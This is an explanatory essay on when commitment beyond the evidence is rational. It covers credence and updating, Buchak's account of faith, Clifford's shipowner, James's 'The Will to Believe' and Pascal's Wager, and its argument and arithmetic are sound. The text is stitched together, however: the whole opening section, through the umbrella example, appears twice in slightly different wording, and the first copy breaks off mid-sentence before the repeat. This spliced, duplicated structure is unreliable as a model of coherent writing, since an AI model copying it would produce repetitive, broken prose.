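# Committing beyond the evidence: doxastic venture, practical commitment and when they are rational

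## What does it mean to commit beyond the evidence?

A woman tells a friend a secret. She has known the friend for years and thinks her discreet, but she could have asked others whether the friend gossips and didn't. If the friend talks, the woman will wish she had asked. Philosophers describe commitments like this one as going "beyond the evidence". Marriages, religious vocations and business partnerships are larger examples. When, if ever, such commitments are rational is a question partly for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly for decision theory, the study of rational choice. The modern debate goes back to a nineteenth-century dispute between W. K. Clifford, who thought it always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence, and William James, who disagreed.

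Writers use the phrase "beyond the evidence" to mean at least four different things, and an argument that works against one may not work against the others. Distinguishing them requires a few terms.

### Evidence, credence and belief

Evidence for or against a claim is whatever bears on its truth, such as what a person has seen, what others have told her, and the arguments she has heard. The friend's record of keeping secrets is evidence that she will keep this one, but the woman's wish that she keep it is not.

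A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, between 0 and 1, that obeys the rules of probability. If the woman has a credence of 0.9 that her friend will stay quiet, she must have a credence of 0.1 that the friend will talk. The philosopher Lara Buchak illustrates credence with bets in *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*. She believes that the sun will rise tomorrow and that the day will be cloudless. She would pay 99 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the sun rises, but not for one that returns a dollar if the day is cloudless.

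Philosophers call changing one's credences in response to evidence updating. The usual rule is that after learning E, a person's credence in X should equal her earlier credence in X *given* E, which is her earlier credence that both are true divided by her earlier credence in E. Suppose the woman thinks that a mutual acquaintance would vouch for her friend with probability 0.8 if the friend is discreet and 0.3 if she is not. Since her credence that the friend is discreet starts at 0.9, she should expect the acquaintance to vouch with probability (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.75. If he does, her credence rises to 0.72 / 0.75 = 0.96. If he declines, it falls to 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9, which is where she began. So although either answer would change her credence, she cannot expect asking to raise or lower it on average.

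Full belief is the ordinary on-off attitude of taking a claim to be true. How it relates to credence is an open question, and Buchak sets out several rival answers. On the strictest, a person is justified in believing a claim only if her evidence makes her certain of it. On a more relaxed view, she needs only a credence above some threshold, such as 0.95 or 0.99. The problem with this view is that it permits inconsistent beliefs. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so a person with a threshold of 0.99 may believe of each ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. The choice between these views affects who counts as overreaching. If the woman flatly believes in her friend's discretion on a credence of 0.9, she has gone too far if belief requires certainty or a credence above 0.95, but not if the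 threshold is 0.85.

To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in practical reasoning, whether or not one believes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* gives one example of acceptance without belief and one of belief without acceptance. In the first, a judge has private evidence, inadmissible in court, that a defendant is innocent. The admissible evidence meets the legal standard for guilt, so she accepts that he is guilty and convicts him without believing it. In the second, a parent at a frozen lake reasonably believes that the ice is thick enough, but still keeps the children off it. The parent plans as though the ice will break because being wrong would be so dangerous.

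Evidentialism is the view that what one ought to believe, or how confident one ought to be, depends only on one's evidence. An evidentialist would say that the woman should not raise her credence from 0.9 to 0.95 just because friends should think well of each other. Buchak is an evidentialist about credences, but she leaves open whether full belief might also depend on other considerations. Much of the later argument depends on whether that combination is stable.

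### Why a gamble is not enough

Buchak's example of an umbrella shows why acting on an uncertain claim does not always mean going beyond the evidence.

A man is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. His credence that it will rain is 0.3. Decision theorists represent how much he values each outcome by a number, its utility: −3 for getting wet, 3 for staying dry with his hands free, and 1 for staying dry while carrying the umbrella. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

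- Leave the umbrella: (0.3 × −3) + (0.7 × 3) = 1.2
- Take the umbrella: (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 1) = 1

On the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the higher score, so the man should leave the umbrella at home. (Buchak favours a more general theory, on which an agent may give extra weight to worse outcomes.) The two acts score equally when his credence in rain is one in three. If the sky darkens on his way to the door and his credence rises to 0.5, leaving the umbrella scores 0 and he should go back for it.

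He may still get wet, but he has not believed anything his evidence fails to support, or treated rain as less likely than he thinks it is. Given how likely he thinks rain is, the risk was worth taking, so his act fits his credence exactly.

Higher stakes don't change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* mentions an unlikely rescuer whom it is rational to trust because no one else is available. This case is like the umbrella case, except that the alternative is worse. The same is true, I think uncontroversially, of a case that the Internet Encyclopedia does describe as going beyond the evidence, and even against it.

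## What does it mean to commit beyond the evidence?

A woman tells a friend a secret. She has known the friend for years and thinks her discreet, but she could have asked others whether the friend gossips and did not. If the friend reveals the secret, the woman will regret not asking. Philosophers describe commitments like this as going "beyond the evidence". Marriages, religious vocations and business partnerships are larger examples. The question of when, if ever, such commitments are rational belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to decision theory, the study of rational choice. The modern debate goes back to a nineteenth-century dispute between W. K. Clifford, who thought it always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence, and William James, who disagreed.

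Writers on the subject use "beyond the evidence" to mean at least four different things, and an argument that succeeds against one may not apply to the others. Telling them apart requires a few terms.

### Evidence, credence and belief

Evidence for or against a claim is whatever bears on its truth, including what a person has seen, what others have told her, and the arguments she has heard. The friend's record of keeping secrets is evidence that she will keep this one, but the woman's wish that she keep it is not.

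A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, between 0 and 1, that obeys the rules of probability. If the woman has a credence of 0.9 that her friend will stay quiet, she must have a credence of 0.1 that the friend will talk. In *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, the philosopher Lara Buchak uses bets to illustrate degrees of confidence. She believes that the sun will rise tomorrow and that the day will be cloudless. She would pay 99 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the sun rises, but not for one that returns a dollar if the day is cloudless.

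Credences change as evidence comes in, and philosophers call this updating. The usual rule is that after learning E, a person's credence in X should equal her earlier credence in X *given* E, which is her earlier credence that both are true divided by her earlier credence in E. Suppose the woman thinks that a mutual acquaintance would vouch for her friend with probability 0.8 if the friend is discreet and 0.3 if she is not. Her credence that the friend is discreet starts at 0.9, so she should expect him to vouch with probability (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.75. If he does, her credence rises to 0.72 / 0.75 = 0.96. If he declines, it falls to 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9, the same as her starting credence. So although either answer will change her credence, she cannot expect asking to make her more or less confident on average.

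Full belief is the on-off attitude of taking a claim to be true. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to credence, and Buchak sets out several rival answers. On the strictest, a person is justified in believing a claim only if she is certain of it on her evidence. On another, justified belief needs only a credence above some threshold, such as 0.95 or 0.99. Lotteries are a problem for this second view. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so a person with a threshold of 0.99 is justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. Which answer is right affects who counts as committing beyond the evidence. If the woman fully believes in her friend's discretion on a credence of 0.9, she goes beyond her evidence if justified belief requires certainty or a credence above 0.95,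 but not if the threshold is 0.85.

To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in practical reasoning, whether or not one believes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* gives an example of acceptance without belief and one of belief without acceptance. In the first, a judge has private, inadmissible evidence that a defendant is innocent. The admissible evidence meets the legal standard for guilt, so she accepts that he is guilty and convicts him without believing it. In the second, a parent reasonably believes that the ice on a frozen lake is thick enough, but still keeps the children off it. The parent plans as though the ice will break because a mistake would be terrible.

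Evidentialism is the view that what one ought to believe, or how confident one ought to be, depends only on one's evidence. An evidentialist would say that the woman should not raise her credence from 0.9 to 0.95 just because friends should think well of each other. Buchak is an evidentialist about credences, but leaves open whether other considerations might also bear on full belief.

### Why a gamble is not enough

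Acting on an uncertain claim does not always mean going beyond the evidence, as Buchak's umbrella example helps to show.

A man is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. His credence that it will rain is 0.3. Decision theorists represent how much he values each outcome by a number, its utility: −3 for getting wet, 3 for staying dry without the umbrella, and 1 for staying dry while carrying it. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

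- Leave the umbrella: (0.3 × −3) + (0.7 × 3) = 1.2
- Take the umbrella: (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 1) = 1

On the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the higher score, so the man should leave the umbrella at home. (Buchak favours a more general theory, on which an agent may give worse outcomes extra weight.) The two acts score equally when his credence in rain is one in three. If the sky darkens as he reaches the door and his credence rises to 0.5, leaving the umbrella scores 0, less than taking it, so he should go back for it.

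He may still get wet, but he has not believed anything his evidence doesn't support, or treated rain as less likely than he thinks it is. His act fits his credence, because he gave the chance of rain its full weight and the bet was still worth taking.

Higher stakes do not change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* mentions an unlikely rescuer whom it may be rational to trust because no one else is available. Trusting him is like taking the umbrella, except that the alternative is much worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps searching for a missing brother despite strong evidence that he is dead, and it classes the search as an act that can go beyond the evidence and even against it. But the search does not seem to require either. If finding him alive would be good enough, a small credence that he is alive can justify a long search, and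 the searcher need not pretend that the credence is any larger.

A similar worry applies to Finlay Malcolm's definition for action in *The Moral and Evidential Requirements of Faith* (2019), on which a person goes beyond the evidence when she acts as if a claim is true although her evidence does not warrant believing it. Taken at face value, this covers the man with no umbrella, so a useful account has to require something more. A 0.7 chance of dry weather hardly warrants the belief that it will stay dry, and he has left home as he would if he were sure of it.

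### Why the literature speaks of faith

Most of the philosophers who have tried to say what else committing beyond the evidence involves write about faith. Religion is the most familiar example of a large commitment made on unsettled evidence, and some of them deliberately start with it. John Bishop (2022), in *Reasonable faith and reasonable fideism*, treats religious, and specifically Christian, commitment to a whole worldview as the model case of a more general kind of faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia also concentrates on belief in God, but it allows that a humanist or an atheist may have faith in the same sense.

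Buchak aims for a still broader account, because she takes religious faith to be a special case of an attitude that people also have towards friends, spouses and bridges. Nothing in the account depends on the claim being religious, so a reader can replace "God exists" with "this marriage will last" and follow the argument just as well.

On Buchak's account, a person can have faith in a claim only if she cares whether it is true, has some positive attitude towards it, and is not already certain of it on her evidence. One can have faith that a friend will quit smoking, but it sounds wrong to say that one has faith that he will keep smoking. The positive attitude is hard to specify, though. Buchak considers a parent who hears from a friend that kidnappers have taken her child. The parent pays the ransom because she has faith that the friend is telling the truth, even though she would much rather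 the friend were lying. Buchak suggests that the parent's positive attitude is towards the friend, and leaves the details for another time. This matters little for questions about rational commitment, since the parent takes the same kind of risk whatever we call her attitude.

### Four things the phrase can mean

One way the woman with the secret can go beyond her evidence is to believe more than it supports. She might be certain when it warrants a credence of 0.9, or believe outright when it warrants suspending judgement. Malcolm distinguishes several ways of doing this. A belief may be out of proportion to the evidence, as when affection leads someone to discount bad reports of a friend. It may also be unconnected to the evidence. A fan who expects a team to lose only because he dislikes it has gone beyond his evidence in Malcolm's sense, even if the team's recent form would have justified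 the same prediction.

Bishop (2002), in *Faith as doxastic venture*, defends the view that a person may sometimes believe beyond what she can rationally justify. In a doxastic (belief-related) venture, a person believes a claim and takes it to be true in her practical reasoning while recognising that the evidence does not adequately support it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do this knowingly. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, finds it hard to imagine a person who thinks that a claim is likely to one degree, believes it to a higher degree, and knows this about herself. Defenders of doxastic venture can reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that nobody has to create the belief at will. A person may already have the belief, from her upbringing for instance, and the venture consists in relying on it.

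The woman, still unsure of her friend, could also decide to act on the assumption that the friend is discreet, without believing it. This is acceptance, and the umbrella example shows how it differs from a bet. Once the man's credence in rain has risen to 0.5, expected utility favours taking the umbrella. But if he accepts that it will stay dry, he leaves rain out of his reasoning, compares only the dry-weather values (3 without the umbrella, 1 with it), and goes out without it. His act then no longer fits his credence, which is still 0.5.

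Andrei Buckareff's *Can faith be a doxastic venture?* (2005) defends this sort of commitment as a *sub-doxastic* venture, in which a religious person pragmatically assumes that God exists. Buchak objects that someone who acts as if they were certain, ignoring every possibility of error, should stake a million dollars to win a penny, which is absurd. This is a good objection to accepting a claim for all purposes, but it has less force if a person accepts the claim only for some purposes, as the judge does in court.

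The woman at the start was striking because she did not ask, which neither of these quite captures. The umbrella calculation compared leaving the umbrella with taking it, but omitted a third option, checking the forecast before deciding. Buchak argues that faith lies in committing to a risky act without first looking for more evidence, and that this can be rational. In her example, Ann and Erin each have a credence of 0.9 that Dan will keep a secret, and they care equally about what happens if he does not. Ann tells him straight away, while Erin first asks a third party about him, hears good things, and then tells him. Although they started with the same evidence and did the same thing in the end, only Ann showed faith in Dan.

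Someone can commit beyond the evidence and still look for more of it. Buchak describes a Christian apologist who searches the historical record for evidence of the resurrection to persuade other people. His research is compatible with his faith because his own churchgoing does not depend on the results. Faith does rule out making his commitment conditional on what he finds.

But evidence can arrive even when nobody looks for it. Suppose the woman has begun to confide in her friend about her divorce when she learns that the mutual acquaintance would not vouch for her friend. Her credence drops to 0.72, but she goes on confiding. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, defends following through on a risky commitment despite counter-evidence, meaning evidence that lowers the credence a person should have in the claim. The woman is not deceiving herself, because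 she lowers her credence as she should while continuing to act as before. She also need not persist against all counter-evidence. Buchak treats the amount a person will tolerate as one measure of how strong her faith is. Persistence matters most in projects that take years, such as a marriage or a graduate degree, because some discouraging news is likely to arrive along the way.

Persistence is different from not asking, though the two are easy to confuse because people who do one often do the other. Someone might refuse on principle to make enquiries about a friend, then drop her at the first rumour. Someone else might question everyone the friend knows, decide to trust her, and stay loyal despite a lot of later gossip.

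Writers disagree about what it means to go *beyond* the evidence and to go *against* it. In the Internet Encyclopedia, going beyond the evidence means believing or acting on evidence that is decent but imperfect, while going against it means believing what the evidence overwhelmingly shows to be false. For Malcolm, a belief that goes beyond the evidence is unjustified by definition, but a person may reasonably go against the evidence by keeping a belief that some of her evidence counts against. He therefore denies that faith requires going beyond the evidence, but grants that it involves a disposition to go against it. Much of his disagreement with other writers results from these different definitions.

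The differences also affect who conflicts with evidentialism. Ann and the woman who goes on confiding at 0.72 both have exactly the credence their evidence supports. An evidentialist about credences can find nothing wrong with what either of them thinks, and has to leave whether they act well to a theory of rational action. But someone who believes more than her evidence supports needs an argument that belief itself may sometimes go beyond the evidence, which Clifford denied.

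## Is it always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence?

The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford first presented his views on belief to the Metaphysical Society in 1876, according to Oliveira's *Clifford, William Kingdon*. He published the essay the following year, and it opens with an example about a ship.

### The shipowner

Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), imagines a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old, poorly built ship. Others have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has returned from many voyages, puts his trust in Providence, and stops suspecting the builders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths despite his sincerity, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence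 as was before him".

In the second version, the ship is sound and completes this voyage and many others. Clifford says this reduces the owner's guilt "not one jot", because his guilt depends on how he came by his belief, and he came by it in the same way whether or not the ship sank.

The two versions are a good argument that guilt does not depend on luck. That principle also protects some people whose voyages go badly. Prindle Institute (2020) describes a cruise line that had a coronavirus outbreak on board although, by its own account, it had followed the public health guidelines and sailed at half capacity. If the shipowner is guilty even when his ship arrives safely, the outbreak alone does not show that the cruise line did wrong. We still have to judge whether following the guidelines was good evidence that the trip was safe, which is harder than judging whether a man has talked himself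 out of his doubts.

But in both versions the shipowner also fails to have the ship inspected and sends her to sea, so the comparison does not show that his fault was his *belief*.

### Believing, inspecting and sailing

Clifford anticipates the objection that only the shipowner's action was wrong, not his belief. The owner might have said that he was certain the ship was sound, but still felt it his duty to have it examined before trusting people's lives to it. Clifford agrees that he would have had this duty, since even someone who cannot help believing something can choose what to do about it. But he denies that a rule about actions is enough, because a person who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt.

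This is plausible of an owner who inspects the hull himself, but less plausible of one who hires a surveyor with no stake in the answer. Suppose an owner has the same unfounded confidence as Clifford's, but hires such a surveyor and keeps the ship in port until it passes inspection. His belief is unjustified, but it is hard to say how he has wronged the passengers. Suppose another owner has a credence of 0.6 that the ship will arrive, which is exactly what his evidence supports, and sends it out anyway because he is insured. His beliefs are not at fault, yet he seems worse than Clifford's owner. So an unsupported belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for wronging the passengers.

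Much of Clifford's criticism of his shipowner still holds if it is aimed at how the man inquired rather than at what he believed. The shipowner had doubts and knew how to settle them, but talked himself out of them instead. Mark Satta, in Justice Everywhere's *A Social Ethics of Belief*, complains that readers remember the story but forget that Clifford called this part of the essay "The Duty of Inquiry". On Satta's reading, people owe it to one another to inquire responsibly as well as to believe responsibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) takes a similar principle from Peter van Inwagen, that it is always wrong to ignore evidence relevant to one's beliefs or to dismiss it in a facile way. The original shipowner breaks this rule, unlike the one who hires a surveyor.

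A duty to inquire is different from evidentialism, since an owner who never inspects his ship may still have a credence that fits the little evidence he has. The owner whose credence is 0.6 doesn't violate a duty to inquire if he has already learned all he can. He is at fault because he imposes a large risk on other people.

Clifford's second example gives more support to blaming people for the belief itself. Agitators on an island accuse members of a religious group of stealing children, and a commission finds the accused innocent on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained. It is bad for a person if her neighbours think she steals children, even if they never act on it. But Clifford's agitators publish their accusations and try to ruin people's careers, so this example does not separate the belief from the actions either.

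### Why Clifford condemns every unsupported belief

A rule for shipowners and agitators could be fairly modest. Clifford wants one that covers everybody, and he has two grounds for it.

Clifford argues that it is always wrong, partly because belief guides action and action affects other people. A belief that has no effect today stays with a person, combines with her other beliefs, and may influence what she does years later. She also passes it on to others, like the villager Clifford mentions whose occasional remarks in the alehouse help to keep a superstition alive or to kill it.

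Clifford also argues that credulity spreads. He compares unsupported belief to theft. A thief may do little harm by taking a particular sum of money, but he makes himself dishonest, and a society of thieves is hardly a society. Similarly, someone who believes what comforts her becomes credulous, and her neighbours learn that they need not be careful about what they tell her. Clifford writes that the credulous man "is father to the liar and the cheat". He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

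Clifford's conclusion is much stronger than his grounds for it. Suppose a man believes, on the strength of one overheard remark, that his great-grandfather was a good dancer. Perhaps this makes him slightly more gullible about other things, but Clifford offers no evidence that it does, and plenty of people seem to be careless in what they believe about their ancestors but careful about whether a ship is safe. Even if the habit is bad, each instance of it need not be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a premise that would close the gap, that people have a *moral* duty to uphold their duties as believers, but that premise needs its own argument. *The virtues of belief* separates the moral claim that people should not hold beliefs they are not entitled to from the claim that entitlement always depends on evidence. It rejects the second claim as a universal rule but keeps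 an ethics of belief.

The worry about credulity is more convincing when it concerns institutions. Silk (2024), in *The Algorithm Made Me Do It*, describes Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set her home care hours, and it cut them severely. The official who visited her could only say that this was what the computer showed. A legal team later found that the algorithm did not account for cerebral palsy. Silk draws Clifford's moral that a habit of accepting such outputs without inquiry puts a whole community at risk. This seems right, but the official could have passed on the new hours without believing they were correct.

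Clifford is also less strict than his slogan. He allows people to believe what others tell them if they have reasonable grounds for thinking the speaker is honest and knows the subject. He also allows the belief that there is hydrogen in the sun, which nobody has visited, because sunlight shows the same spectral lines as hydrogen in a laboratory. When a busy man protests that he has no time to study the evidence, Clifford replies, "Then he should have no time to believe." But Clifford thinks people often have a duty to act on probabilities that do not justify belief, partly because acting is how they get better evidence.

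Recent scholars disagree about how seriously to take the slogan. *Honesty and inquiry* treats it as a rhetorical flourish and denies that the scheming shipowner is typical of the believers Clifford wanted to blame. *Reorienting Clifford's evidentialism* (2024) keeps the traditional evidentialist reading but bases it on social trust, which it takes to be Clifford's basic moral principle. Social trust helps explain why the shipowner's belief was wrong, since his passengers were relying on him, but it does less to explain why the belief of the man with the dancing great-grandfather would be.

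### James's exception

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James agrees with Clifford about most beliefs. He thinks there is seldom any hurry in the natural sciences, and that it is wise to wait for the evidence. He also denies that people can believe whatever they choose. Nobody can decide to believe that Abraham Lincoln is a myth, or that the two dollars in their pocket are a hundred.

James points out that many beliefs have what he calls passional causes, which are causes other than the recognition of evidence, such as hope, fear, partisanship and the pressure of one's social set. He tells his audience that they believe in democracy and the conservation of energy largely because those opinions have prestige. He argues that our passional nature may, and indeed must, settle a genuine option that "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds", though one could instead take the influence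 of passional causes as a reason to try harder to follow Clifford.

An option is a choice between hypotheses, and it is genuine if it meets three conditions:

- It is *living* if each hypothesis strikes the person as a real possibility. For James's listeners the choice between agnosticism and Christianity was living, while the choice between theosophy and Islam probably was not. Whether an option is living depends on who is choosing.
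- It is *forced* if there is no way to avoid choosing. James also uses an umbrella as an example. Going out with it or without it is not a forced option, because one can stay at home. "Either accept this truth or go without it" is forced.
- It is *momentous* if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are significant and the decision is hard to reverse. James's example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. A chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis that comes to nothing has lost only his time, so his option is trivial.

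### The argument from two aims

James's case against Clifford runs roughly as follows:

1. When an option is forced, a person who suspends judgement loses the good of believing a truth just as surely as a person who rejects it.
2. So suspending judgement has a risk of its own. It protects her from error at the price of possibly missing the truth.
3. Gaining truth and avoiding error are different aims, and the evidence for a claim does not say how to weigh one against the other.
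4. If the evidence cannot settle the claim either, something other than evidence decides the matter whichever way she goes. For Clifford it is the fear of being duped.
5. So Clifford is in no position to forbid belief in the name of pure intellect.

For the first step, James describes a man who will not propose to a woman until he is sure that she will turn out to be an angel after the wedding. He loses her as surely as if he had married someone else. But he loses her because he does not propose, and he could propose while thinking a happy marriage only fairly likely. The step needs a good that depends on *believing*, and James thinks that religion offers one, since on his account it claims that people are better off even now if they believe. Bishop adds that whether an option is forced depends on how one puts it. "Shall I believe this or not?" is forced, while "Shall I believe this or believe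 the opposite?" leaves room to do neither. The option is forced for a particular person when what matters to her is whether she believes.

The third step is the best part of the argument. A person could avoid all error by believing nothing, or avoid missing any truth by believing everything, so any sensible policy has to trade one aim against the other. Suppose a true belief scores 1, a false belief scores −*w*, and suspending judgement scores 0. If the probability of the claim is *p*, believing it has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*w*, which beats suspending judgement when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). For someone who thinks an error is as bad as a truth is good, *w* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 means treating an error as 19 times as bad as a truth is good, and a threshold of 0.99 means 99 times. Evidence about the claim itself can't determine *w*, so James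 is right that any verdict that the evidence is "insufficient" depends on a value judgement.

Still, this doesn't establish James's conclusion. Once a person has settled how much she minds error, a claim's probability determines whether she may believe it, whether or not the claim is welcome. Someone whose threshold for belief is 0.5 may not believe a pleasant claim with a probability of 0.3. James therefore needs the condition that the evidence cannot decide the question. His argument works best for claims that have no definite probability on the evidence, and philosophers dispute whether there are any.

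The fourth step also treats Clifford unfairly. James compares him to a general who would rather keep his soldiers out of battle forever than risk a single wound, and remarks that "our errors are surely not such awfully solemn things". But Clifford has a moral reason to fear error, which is that it harms other people, as the shipowner's error harmed the emigrants. James defends a right to believe "at our own risk", whereas Clifford thinks that every belief puts others at risk too. Clifford is convincing about beliefs like the shipowner's, but much less so about private beliefs that nobody acts on, where James's argument is strongest.

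Bishop reads James's last step as applying the argument to the prohibition itself. Whether to allow passional belief is also a genuine option that evidence cannot settle, so anyone who forbids it has relied on passion too. Bishop concedes that a tight argument would need more. If Clifford's rule rests on temperament, he is inconsistent, but that would not make the believer right.

### When confidence helps to make a claim true

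James has another set of examples that work differently and are easier to accept. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999) reproduces the best known, from James's essay "The Sentiment of Rationality". A climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. He will probably jump well if he is confident, but if he has just read Clifford and hesitates, he will tire, tremble and fall.

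Suppose the climber knows that he has a 0.8 chance of succeeding if he is confident and a 0.3 chance if he is afraid. If he notices that he is confident, his evidence supports a credence of 0.8, so he can believe that he will probably succeed without going beyond the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this reply for a similar case, a cancer patient whose chances improve if he firmly believes that he will survive. The patient's knowledge that his belief improves his chances may itself count as evidence. But if the climber notices that he is afraid, his evidence supports a credence of 0.3, and his fear fits that evidence just as well. Each attitude produces the evidence that supports it, so he can't choose between them on the evidence. He can choose confidence because he wants to live, and Clifford has no reason to object.

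The case is harder if only complete certainty will steady the climber's legs. He must then be certain of success even though his certainty makes it only 0.8 likely, so he has to go beyond his evidence. It would be perverse to advise him to doubt. A defender of Clifford could answer that the belief is unjustified but useful in the way a drug to calm his nerves might be. That leaves open whether such usefulness can ever be a reason to *believe*.

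Friendship is James's more ordinary example. Whether you like me often depends on whether I meet you halfway and show that I expect you to. If I wait for proof, the liking may never come. This is true, but the other person responds to warmth and trust, which someone can show while still unsure of the answer. (James also admires the suitor who wins women's hearts by insisting that they must love him. This example has aged less well.)

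He also describes a train on which a few robbers loot a whole carriage because each passenger, though brave enough to fight, fears that nobody else will. If all the passengers expected the others to fight back, they would all do so. But a single passenger who becomes convinced that the others will join him is likely to stand up alone and be shot, since his conviction does little to move them.

The climber's confidence is reasonable because it makes his success more likely. The shipowner's confidence doesn't make his ship any sounder, and it makes a safe arrival less likely, because without it he might have paid for the overhaul. James accepts that in physical nature "facts are what they are quite independently of us", and he doesn't suggest that believing in God could make God exist. The climber's success therefore doesn't support belief in God or in the soundness of a ship.

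James has a different argument for the religious case. A man who demanded proof of every word his companions said would never get to know them, and if the universe has a personal character, it might likewise withhold its evidence from anyone who makes no advances. Here belief would help a person *discover* a fact that already holds. But she could make the advances without yet believing, by praying or going to church to see what comes of it, and Clifford approves of acting on probabilities to get evidence. His doubts about whether the shipowner could inspect his own ship fairly apply to her only if she has to be convinced before she begins. It would then be hard for her to tell whether she was finding new evidence or reading her conviction into whatever happened.

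### Does James license wishful thinking?

James doesn't license the shipowner's belief that his ship was sound. A survey could have settled the question, and the owner could have kept the ship in port until he had one, so nothing forced him to answer without evidence. James and Clifford can therefore agree about the shipowner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James returns to a broadly evidentialist position wherever his conditions are not met.

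James's stated conditions would permit some unpleasant beliefs. Bishop imagines, for example, a person for whom believing in a white-supremacist God is a living, forced and momentous option, on a question that evidence may be unable to settle. He responds by adding a moral condition on the motive for the belief.

Another difficulty is that the person who wants to believe also has to judge whether the evidence can settle the question. The shipowner might have told himself that nobody can really know how a ship will behave in a storm, which is true in a way but also suits what he wants to believe. *The virtues of belief* criticizes Clifford for paying too little attention to self-deception, but this criticism seems to apply more strongly to James. Someone who deceives himself under Clifford's rule must at least persuade himself that he has good evidence, whereas under James's rule he only has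 to persuade himself that there is none to be had, and then he has no reason to look.

A defender of James could still appeal to moral questions. James argues that science can tell us what exists, but not what is good, and that people who wait for proof before holding any moral belief will never hold one. *Permission to believe* (2020) concedes something close to this by restricting Clifford's principle to descriptive beliefs, about how things are, and exempting prescriptive ones. That would protect the conviction that cruelty is wrong but not belief in God, since whether God exists is a descriptive question.

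Both men also assume that belief and action are hard to separate. Clifford says that one cannot condemn the sailing without condemning the belief behind it. James says in a footnote that belief is measured by action, so anyone who forbids religious belief also forbids people to act as they would if they believed. But the judge in the earlier example convicts a man she thinks innocent, and people often act on claims they don't believe. So a rule about sailing can protect the emigrants whatever the owner believes, and James's hesitant suitor can propose without first making himself sure. James's argument requires belief itself only where the good comes from believing, as it does for the climber whose legs will not hold him unless he is certain.

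## Can practical reasons justify a belief?

James's climber would be better off if he were certain that he could make the leap, whatever his evidence. That may give him a reason to believe it, or only a reason to wish he believed it. Philosophers often approach this question through a simpler case, Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God.

### Pascal's Wager

Pascal, a French mathematician, left the argument among the notes that his editors published in 1670 as the *Pensées*. He supposes that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and treats belief as a bet. With arbitrary numbers for the finite outcomes, a modern version looks like this:

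| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | −10 |
| Do not believe | 0 | 0 |

If a person's credence that God exists is *p*, believing has an expected utility of (*p* × ∞) + (1 − *p*) × −10. This is infinite for any *p* above zero, while not believing has an expected utility of 0. So even someone with a credence of one in a million should believe. The argument does not raise that credence, so someone could accept every step and still think that God almost certainly does not exist.

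Because the reward in Pascal's wager is infinite, the wager doesn't favour believing outright over policies that only might lead to belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that a person could toss a coin and believe only if it lands heads. Half of an infinite expected utility is still infinite, so this policy has the same expected utility as believing outright. The same is true of going out for a beer, if there is a small chance that it leads to conversion.

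The many-gods objection adds columns to the table for other possible gods. If there might be a god who rewards only honest doubters, then not believing also has infinite expected utility, and the calculation no longer favours either option. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could use Pascal's reasoning just as well. George Schlesinger, a defender of the Wager, replied that when several options have infinite expected utility, one should take the option most likely to bring the reward. This rule also deals with the coin, but it requires the bettor to judge which god is likelier, and for that she needs evidence.

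Finite rewards have the same effect. Suppose each god's reward is worth 1,000, believing has a value of −10 if Pascal's God does not exist, and a person's credence in him is 0.05. The expected value of believing is then (0.05 × 1,000) − (0.95 × 10) = 40.5. If her credence in the god of honest doubters is 0.01, the expected value of not believing is 10, so she should believe. Raising that credence to 0.045 raises the expected value of not believing to 45, and she should then not believe.

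A different objection is that nobody can believe at will. Pascal anticipates this by imagining an opponent who protests that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to do what others did before him, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows. That may work, but the bet directly gives the unbeliever a reason to go to mass, not to believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that asks only for religious practice. Someone with strong evidence against God's existence may still rationally pray and join a religious community, because she has much to gain and little to lose. Her reasons are then ordinary reasons for action. Pascal, however, wants her to end up believing, through a process uncomfortably like the one that led Clifford's shipowner to trust his ship.

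### Does belief answer to the same reasons as action?

Pragmatists about belief think that the benefits of believing can be reasons to believe. Susanna Rinard defends an especially simple version in *No Exception for Belief* (2017). She argues that if wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the best expected consequences, then believing that it will rain is rational under the same condition. Evidence still matters on her view, because true beliefs are usually more useful than false ones, but it has no special authority.

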